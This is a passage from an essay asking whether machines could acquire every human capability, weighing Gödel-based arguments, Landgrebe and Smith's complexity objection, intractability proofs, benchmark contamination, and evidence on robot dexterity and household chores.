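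Pooling the abilities of all machines in M still leaves a gap in the argument, because machines that are possible separately may not be possible together. For example, if two machines each needed most of the world's supply of some rare metal, people could build either one but not both.

Engineers could close much of the gap by combining specialised machines into one system, with a dispatcher that recognises each task and passes it to the right machine. People can recognise what a task requires, so if the argument is sound, a machine could too. For purely computational tasks, the whole system could be a single computer. Turing's universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description it has in memory, which is essentially how one laptop can run both a chess program and a translator.

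The argument applies even to jobs that need several skills at once, such as helping a patient out of bed, though these seem to be a problem for bundling. Each such job is itself a human capability, so the argument implies that some machine could do the whole job, and engineers could put that machine in the bundle.

A finite number of people produce every human capability, so a finite number of machines could too. About eight billion faithful emulations of people, with suitable bodies, would be enough, and they could form teams as people do. Fewer would be needed if each machine could learn many careers. Engineers would not need to build a separate machine for each human task, which they could never finish doing because the tasks are endless.

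Limited computing power could still be an obstacle. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, running eight billion emulations at once would take about 2,700 times the computing power of Colossus 2. Running them one at a time would take only enough computing power for one brain, although the system would have to store them all. So a bundle might be able to do any human task long before it could do every human task at the same time.

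Some capabilities exclude one another, meaning that having one rules out having the other. A person small enough to crawl through a narrow gap in a cave can't also be heavy enough to anchor a tug-of-war team. Similarly, someone who has never read a detective novel can find out whether its ending comes as a surprise, but the editor who knows every clue no longer can. Two abilities don't exclude each other just because they can't be used at the same time. A musician can have the ability to play both the piano and the violin, even though nobody can play both at once.

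A machine with one fixed body and one shared memory would face the same conflicts. A bundle with several bodies and separate memories could avoid them, as humanity does. People have all these capabilities between them, so the capabilities can coexist in a population even if no single person or machine could have them all.

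## Has anyone shown that some human capability is out of a machine's reach?

Three well-known arguments are meant to show that some human capability is beyond every possible machine, which would refute the inclusion claim. One starts from a theorem in logic, another from the mathematics of complex systems such as brains, and the third from the theory of how much computation different problems require. None succeeds, although the argument about complex systems identifies a real obstacle to copying a brain.

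### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions, called axioms, with rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if no one can derive both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it can't prove every truth about numbers.

For any such system, Gödel's method produces a sentence G that means roughly "this system contains no proof of G". If the system contained a proof of G, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G. This is what G means, so G is true.

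Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can:

1. A machine has a limited number of basic operations and built-in assumptions, so everything it could ever prove corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it can't prove that system's Gödel sentence.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
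4. So whatever machine anyone builds, a person can do something that it can't.

Engineers could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine programmed to keep adding Gödel sentences forever would still have another one. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect and that the question they couldn't answer was trivial, but one failure is enough for his argument.

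Even if every step were correct, the argument would only rule out a single machine that could prove every sentence a person can prove. Lucas allowed that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though no machine could simulate every piece. He compared this to the fact that every number has a larger one, though no number is larger than all the others. So for each sentence a person can prove, some machine could prove it too. If the machine set M pools all possible machines, the argument doesn't identify any sentence that belongs in the remainder.

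Lucas's defenders could answer that beating any machine on request is a human capability that no machine has. But it isn't clear that people have it either.

### Do people know that they are consistent?

Gödel's theorem shows that G is true if the system is consistent. A machine can prove that "if" statement as well as a person can. To assert G outright, a person must also know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

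In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) asks what people would be like if some formal system F captured all their reasoning. Suppose F is sound, meaning it proves only truths. People could then follow Gödel's proof and see that F's Gödel sentence is true if F is consistent. They could not tell whether F is consistent, as we would expect if F is as complicated as a brain. This matches what people can actually do, so their grasp of Gödel's theorem is no evidence that they aren't machines.

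The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a related objection by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. Logicians can write down Gödel sentences for the systems in their textbooks because they understand those systems well. They may never understand the system behind their own reasoning well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. But help with writing the sentence down wouldn't show that it was true, because the system's consistency would still be in doubt.

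The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that people don't assert just anything, and they give up a contradiction when they notice one. He also thought people have to assume their own consistency to think at all.

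Neither reply shows that people are consistent. People may have to assume that they are and still be wrong, and a well-hidden contradiction might do no harm for centuries. Lucas himself mentions that the common-sense idea of a set turned out to be contradictory. Mathematicians also make mistakes that go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody showed that the proof was flawed until 1890.

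People also face a version of the limit that Lucas finds in machines. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and other people can consistently say so. They can therefore do something that Lucas can't, but this hardly shows that they have a different kind of mind. Lucas can't consistently assert the sentence only because it is about him, and a consistent machine can't prove its own Gödel sentence for much the same reason.

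### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and improved on it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The second book includes a new argument that doesn't require anyone to examine a complicated system and check that it is sound. Penrose (1996) restates it in a reply to critics, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A mathematician considers the hypothesis that a formal system F contains every method of proof available to people.
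2. She trusts those methods. So if the hypothesis is true, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the hypothesis added as an axiom.
3. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. She has just worked this out from the hypothesis by her own methods, so F′ should be able to prove it too.
5. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so the hypothesis is false, whatever system F is.

Chalmers considers this much better than Lucas's argument but objects to the second step, in which the mathematician is certain that her methods are sound. He argues that such certainty by itself leads to a contradiction. Suppose a reasoner who is certain of being consistent considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If they believed it, they would notice that they did and see that it was false, which would make them inconsistent. They are certain that they are consistent, so they conclude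 that they don't believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so now they do believe it.

This reasoning applies whether or not the reasoner is a machine. So when Penrose's mathematician reaches a contradiction, the mistake may be her certainty about herself rather than the hypothesis that a formal system captures her reasoning.

Penrose replied by limiting the argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. "I do not believe this sentence" isn't such a statement, so the paradox doesn't arise. Penrose describes an imaginary system that judges all such statements correctly and can safely trust its own judgments, which shows that trusting oneself need not be contradictory. But the system isn't a computer, as Penrose points out, and the example gives no reason to think that people are like it. Someone who believes that minds are machines can still deny that mathematicians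 know for certain that all their methods are sound, even for these statements.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his own theorem. In a 1951 lecture quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or certain problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thought it clear that Gödel believed the first, but the theorem doesn't establish which is true. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees with Gödel and other leading logicians that the theorems alone don't show that minds aren't machines.

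In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved a more limited result using similar ideas. It covers AI systems that never give a wrong answer, though they may answer "don't know", and whose users assume they are never wrong. In the simplest case, a program asks the system whether the program will always stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. An accurate system therefore can't answer yes, so the program stops. Users can work this out because they trust the system, but the system can never give the right answer.

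This doesn't separate people from every possible machine, because a second machine given the assumption that the first one was accurate could reach the same conclusion as the users. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does.

In practice, mathematicians' advantage over machines has shrunk quickly, with AI models solving several famous open problems in 2026. But these successes don't refute Lucas, who already granted that machines might be better than people at nearly all of mathematics. A machine could prove a thousand new theorems and still have a Gödel sentence it couldn't prove. The argument's weak point is its claim that people could do any better in the machine's position.

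### Are brains too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, take a different approach. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher, and both accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They argue that AGI, which they define as AI at least equal to human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons:

1. The only way to engineer AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
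2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they think that even the general intelligence of a crow is out of reach. They use "complex system" to mean one whose parts depend on one another, that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and whose behaviour changes with context and over time. They contrast such systems with "logic systems", which behave in ways that explicit equations can describe.

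In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith base their argument mainly on a property called non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ, so the average over many cases may be a poor guide to any one of them.

They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round:

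(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

But a player who goes on playing will win about half the rounds and lose about half. Each pair of one win and one loss multiplies the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money and pull the average up.

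Landgrebe and Smith think this kind of mismatch undermines machine learning. Training picks a model that makes few errors on past examples, in the hope that it will make few on new ones. That hope is justified if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old, meaning the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. But people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data don't capture, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that good results in training can't guarantee good results in the world.

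The gamble is very easy to model, however, since two lines of arithmetic give both averages. So non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which lack its recurring patterns. Their argument also depends on the claim that nobody can find good enough patterns in human behaviour, and the gamble doesn't support that claim.

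### Their answer to the physical argument

The physical version of the Church–Turing thesis implies that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the thesis is only a conjecture, and that a simulation would also need the right equations and starting conditions. They say that finding these for a brain would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and that nobody can make the measurements this would require.

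This is a serious objection to copying a brain particle by particle. It is weaker against less detailed copies, because nobody has shown that a copy must track every particle to have the same abilities. Nobody can yet simulate a human brain neuron by neuron either, but that is a far smaller task.

Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events and wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated couldn't predict that either. With a suitable body, the simulation would cope with surprises as well as that person does, and the inclusion claim requires no more than that.

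They also accept that their position is compatible with "in-principle simulability", but they deny that anyone could ever obtain the necessary models. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, their argument is really about feasibility. If they were right, that would still matter a great deal, but it wouldn't show that machines with every human capability are impossible in principle.

### Has anyone proved that the models are impossible?

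William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher and a colleague of Smith's, replied to the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that saying complex systems "cannot" be modelled might mean that nobody currently knows how to model them, or that no method of modelling them could exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, but Rapaport argues that their evidence supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof like Turing's, which showed that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

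Landgrebe and Smith consider the possibility of new mathematics, but they argue that it would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that great physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. People who lived before calculus could not have imagined it, yet it was still invented.

Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs such an accurate model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would already be an improvement. All models leave things out, which often makes them more useful. Someone flying a hot-air balloon needs to know how warm air behaves, and a description of every atom in the balloon would only get in the way. Rapaport compares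 Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

The moon comparison applies best to the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to build AGI. Chess programs show that a machine can match what people do without working as they do. Conversation is a better test, because Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. In the book, they argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots now converse routinely, and nobody had to model a brain to build them. They sometimes respond badly, but people also sometimes miss a pun or fail to recognise a cry for help.

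People also meet situations unlike anything in their past, so if a changing world makes learning from experience unreliable, it does so for people too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond well to such situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But they also hold that the brain is a physical system that does this without a complete mathematical model of the world. So coping with a changing world doesn't require such a model, and they would need some other reason to think that machines can't do it.

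They could answer that computers, unlike brains, can only carry out mathematical models. That is true in a sense, but a program can choose actions without having a model that predicts everything around it. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting who will open the window. Learning systems can do much more, and some already handle some novelty, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it got a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. These games are still far simpler and more orderly than a family argument or a hospital ward, so the result doesn't show that machines can cope with every unfamiliar situation.

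### Are the test scores misleading?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI's high scores prove little, because models have often seen the questions or their answers in training. Their example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best models scored close to 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

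OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith cite this as another reason to distrust the scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. Flaws of that kind lower a model's score, so they don't support the suspicion that the scores are too high.

Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, when it was released, while comparable models had scored over 70% on the older test. The new problems are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so memorised answers can't account for the whole difference. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contaminated training data is reliable in all circumstances. This is good reason to distrust a high score on any public test, but Landgrebe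 and Smith accept that flawed tests don't show the capability is absent.

Contamination can't explain a proof of something that nobody had proved before, because a model can't have memorised it, though the model may have learned its methods from published work, as mathematicians do. About 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Confident prose can't affect a proof checker's result, though Landgrebe and Smith say it does affect the grades that language models give other models' answers.

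These proofs count heavily against one of Landgrebe and Smith's predictions, that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of words or symbols missing from their training material, because a new proof is a long sequence of that kind. But mathematics has fixed rules, so it is closer to what they call a logic system than to a conversation or a society. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show what machines can do where the rules keep changing.

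### Is learning to behave like a person too hard to compute?

Some problems have solutions that no computer could find in a reasonable time. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, such as its square or cube. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have proved that creating a system with humanlike cognition is intractable. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

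Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, sets out their proof before criticising it. It concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as they like from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would predict:

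Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here s is a new situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be humanlike in that situation. Suppose there are 100 possible replies to a question and five of them are humanlike. A random guess succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin, ε, which can be very small. Beating chance by that margin is a far lower standard than matching human ability, so a proof that even this is intractable would be a strong result.

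Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem. They prove it by showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, each example has a yes-or-no label. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. A fast learning method would settle this, because it would find a program that beats chance in the first case and fail to find one in the second.

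The claim that such problems are intractable rests on an unproved assumption closely related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In October 2026, AI models refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially, roughly multiplying by a constant factor each time the problem grows by a fixed amount.

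The refutation leaves P versus NP open, so it doesn't undermine the Ingenia theorem. A method can be much faster than exponential and still be too slow to be practical. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, for a problem of size 10,000.

Guerzhoy's objection concerns the distribution D, which van Rooij and colleagues introduce as the distribution of human behaviour. Their proof requires a learning method that works for any distribution, but human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the photographs they look at contain edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method might exploit this structure to do well on human behaviour but fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

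Similarly, no program can shorten every possible file, but photographs are easy to compress because neighbouring parts tend to look alike. If D can be anything, the theorem shows only that some things are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out something machines can already do. Someone could replace humanlike behaviour with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to do that well in 2012, so something must be wrong with the proof.

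Supporters of van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair their argument by pointing out that people can carry out complicated procedures, some of which might be impossible to learn from examples. Encrypting a message with a secret random key is an extreme case, because nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. But Guerzhoy doesn't consider this an interesting learning problem. It also wouldn't give people an advantage, since they need the key too, and a machine that has it can encrypt the message just as a person does. For most procedures, the training data might also include people's written working or a program that does the same job, either of which would make the procedure easier to learn.

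A successful proof would also have to allow for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of every learning method that make some patterns easier to find than others. The networks that researchers commonly use for images, for example, have biases that suit photographs. Children learn to behave like people partly from examples, with the help of whatever evolution has built into their brains. If brains compute, which van Rooij and colleagues consider a useful idea for cognitive science, then learning humanlike behaviour is tractable for at least one kind of learner. Evolution took a very long time to produce that learner, so engineers might not find an equally good starting point soon. Guerzhoy accepts that they might never find one, but points out that nobody has proved it impossible.

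## Can machines match human physical skill?

Learning from examples has worked much better for language and mathematics than for housework, even though far more people can do housework than advanced mathematics. AI models now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but no robot can reliably do a household's laundry from start to finish, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

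### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard and perhaps impossible to make them see and move around as well as a one-year-old child. This pattern is now known as "Moravec's paradox".

Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors had been sensing the world and moving through it for about a billion years, and evolution had built that experience into large parts of the human brain. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. We are so good at physical tasks that we don't notice how difficult they are, while mathematics seems hard only because our brains have had so little time to adapt to it.

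The paradox also appears within robotics. At a conference covered by Fortune (2025), speakers warned that robots able to do backflips often struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. A robot can rehearse a backflip on the same flat floor each time, but it has to handle glasses and staircases that vary.

The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard they are for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the easy tasks are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. They mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people or for machines but not both, and anyone who looks only at those will see a paradox.

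This is a good reason not to use the paradox for forecasting. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines, until deep learning suddenly made them much better at it around 2012. But the claim that machine capabilities could come to include every human capability doesn't depend on any general pattern. If people can button a shirt and machines can't, then machines still lack a human capability, regardless of why researchers became interested in that task.

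*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody posts instructions for moving your arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how. This knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. The explanation is compatible with Moravec's, since people had little reason to write down what evolution had made easy for them, but it is more encouraging for engineers because they can collect more data.

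### What a hand does with a key and a button

To get a key out of a pocket, a person has to tell it from coins and tissues by touch and keep hold of it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks summarises the research on how hands do this in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025). The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect shape and texture, while others detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so the person can grip harder before it falls. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how much force is on it.

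In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she takes about four times as long and fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, although she can still see the matches and feel forces through the rest of her hand. She had relied on her fingertips all her life, so the film may exaggerate how badly a hand would do if it had learned without feeling in them. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job, Brooks replied that her dexterity is still very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

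Buttoning a shirt adds the problem of handling soft cloth, which changes shape when pulled. The fingers also hide the buttonhole just as the button goes through. If the button slips back out, a person feels it and tries again, usually without thinking.

Robots face different obstacles in different parts of these tasks:

| Part of the task | Main obstacle for robots |
|---|---|
| Telling a key from a coin out of sight | Sensors: artificial touch is crude and fragile |
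| Reaching into a pocket or sleeve | Actuators: many grippers are too bulky |
| Pressing hard enough but not too hard | Sensors and data: recordings contain little information about force |
| Handling cloth of any shape or thickness | Data: robots need many varied examples |
| Noticing a slip and starting again | Control: the robot has to change its plan partway through |

Operating a robot by remote control can show whether its body is the obstacle. If a person can get the robot to do a task this way, its body is good enough, and it lacks data or control. If even a skilled operator can't, training the robot more won't help. For example, Physical Intelligence didn't try to have its robot turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

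### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Several companies are building humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, and hope to teach them manual work with recordings of people doing it. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes one such plan, in which the company's robots learned to find their way through cluttered rooms from video filmed from a person's point of view. Brooks argues that this method won't teach robots to use their hands:

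1. Machines learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text by training on huge amounts of data.
2. In each case, engineers first converted the data into a form that kept what mattered. For speech, they split the sound into frequency bands, drawing on methods developed for telephone networks.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Nobody has comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch.
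5. So robots won't become dexterous by training on video alone.

Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to choose their next action directly from current sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Brooks expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

A test of the argument came within months. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed 15 household challenges that seemed likely to defeat robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson recounts that robots from the company Physical Intelligence soon completed 11 of them, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter on bread. He had thought both tasks would require sensing force,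 but then learned that the robots had no force sensors.

These robots have cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers, and can estimate force from how things bend. When a knife presses on bread, the camera records the blade bending and the bread squashing. This weakens the third step of Brooks's argument, because even if people need touch for a task, a machine may get the same information in another way.

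The results were still far from human skill. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, and Physical Intelligence had to collect new data for each task, though most tasks needed less than nine hours of it. Holson warns that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. When he set a harder round of challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, nobody had yet got a robot to hang up the dress shirt, peel an orange without a tool, or use a key one-handed. Cameras are also less useful inside a pocket, and Holson says nobody knows yet how robots will find keys there.

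Physical Intelligence's robots also learned from more than video of people. Human operators steered them through each task many times, and the underlying model had already trained on data from many other robot tasks. A comparison model without that earlier training completed none of the challenges. In separate experiments, Physical Intelligence found that models with larger and more varied earlier robot training represented human and robot data more similarly and did better on tests of generalisation. This suggests that video of people can be useful, but as a supplement to robot data.

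According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's later control model also receives touch data from sensors in the fingertips, along with images from cameras in the palms. Brooks seems to have underestimated what cameras can do, but the claim that video of people won't be enough on its own has held up so far.

### Chores in unfamiliar homes

The best evidence about housework comes from Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels without any training in those homes. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to a Chinese report, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

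Under the test's strict rules, a robot passed only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure's chief executive also posted four hours of footage, which is harder to stage than a short clip (Adcock, 2026).

If the 420 trials were independent, the true success rate would probably be within about five percentage points of 56%. The uncertainty is larger because trials in the same home have the same furniture and lighting, so they aren't fully independent. Even so, the robots did much worse than people would. Most adults could pick up 15 toys in a stranger's living room nearly every time.

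Figure also tested an otherwise identical model that hadn't trained on the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour, and that model succeeded only 9% of the time (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). This strongly supports the view that a shortage of data was holding robots back. But the robots had already practised these three chores elsewhere, so the test shows that they can do a familiar chore in a new home, but not whether they could learn a new one there.

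Simulated tests cover a wider range of tasks. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot-control programs, before and after a round of improvement, on room layouts that were new to them. *ZimaBlue* (2026) tested a model 50 times on each of 50 kitchen tasks.

| Simulated task | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 100% | *PyRUA-REAL* |
| Close a fridge | 96% | *ZimaBlue* |
| Stack bowls | 86% | *PyRUA-REAL* |
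| Fold clothes | 59% | *PyRUA-REAL* |
| Load a dishwasher | 54% | *ZimaBlue* |
| Plug in a charger | 23% | *PyRUA-REAL* |
| Insert a key | 18% | *PyRUA-REAL* |
| Pack identical lunches | 6% | *ZimaBlue* |

The *PyRUA-REAL* figures were measured after the improvement, which raised the success rate for stacking bowls from 0% to 86% but for inserting keys only from 0% to 18%. Inserting keys and chargers leaves little room for error, while packing lunches takes many steps. The kitchen model averaged 78% on single-step tasks. If packing a lunch took ten such steps and errors were independent, the model would succeed about 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰), close to its actual rate of 6%.

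A robot also has to judge what a household needs. *HomeLoop* (2026) put Google's Gemma model in charge of a simulated robot. Gemma passed 11 tasks in one home but failed nine of them in at least one other, even though a scripted program had shown they were possible there. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while someone was cooking. Gemma got only one attempt at each task in each new home, so some of the failures may have been bad luck.

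More capable models may have better judgment. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's Astra direct a humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. Astra chose from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. On film, the robot gathers up coffee bags, throws away spoiled milk and fetches someone's medicine. The film shows that a general AI model can run a robot it wasn't specially trained for, but not how often it would succeed.

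### Faster than Usain Bolt

Robots have already passed people at sprinting. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. The robot didn't run like Bolt or any other human, according to the sport scientists in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), but a machine can match a human sprint time without copying how people run.

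Smith (2026) reports in *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* that the record-breaking robot ran into a wall after the finish. Bolt could also slow down safely, so a machine that can only sprint lacks part of his skill. Robot builders regard sprinting as the easy part of their job, according to Popa (2026) in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*. Handling a shirt is harder than running on a flat track to a fixed finish line, because the shirt changes shape as soon as the robot picks it up.

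### Who is doing the work?

A video of a robot doing housework may not show whether a person is steering it. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that will arrive with only basic autonomy. Salvador reports that owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through harder tasks. Any chore that needs the expert doesn't belong in the machine set M.

A company can also arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. In June 2026, a robot called SeeLight S1 took under eight minutes to serve a breakfast of bread and microwaved chicken in a model apartment (Shen and Du, 2026, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). The demonstration shows that the robot can carry out the steps there, but a real kitchen may have dirty dishes on the counter and a child in the way. The robot's maker has sent a first batch of 100 into household testing, which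 should be much more informative.

### Does any physical skill resist in principle?

None of this evidence points to a physical skill that machines could never have. Hands are physical systems, so the argument that people could in principle build a machine to do whatever a brain does also applies to hands. Brooks doesn't claim otherwise, and wants more funding for university research on touch. Brooks also predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, many with wheels instead of feet and simple grippers instead of hands.

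Human bodies still have an advantage in energy use. A walking person stores energy in the Achilles tendon and reuses it on the next step, while most humanoids rely on powerful motors to stay upright, which makes them dangerous when they fall. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that it then needs about eight times as much energy to move in the same way. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which rules out having one help someone out of bed. But engineers have built mechanical walkers that walk down a gentle slope without a motor, so efficient walking isn't unique to living things. A robot on wheels can avoid much of the problem.

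Durability is also improving. In 2025 Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed robot fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory that year, according to Salvador, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. The robot did a single repetitive job behind safety barriers, whereas a human hand can do varied work for decades.

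Human hands have the advantage of repairing themselves. A cut finger heals in a week or two, while a robot's torn fingertip has to be replaced. If the task is to keep working for forty years, replacement parts would do just as well as healing, provided that machines make and fit them. A stricter test could require the robot to regrow its own tissue. Living bodies prove that this is physically possible, but no current robot can do it to the same extent.

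People smell and taste through receptors in the nose and mouth that respond to particular molecules. A machine that detected the same molecules equally well could notice a gas leak or burnt toast. To judge whether a soup needs salt, it would also have to know what people like, which it could learn from their ratings. It wouldn't have to enjoy the soup, since enjoyment isn't a capability.

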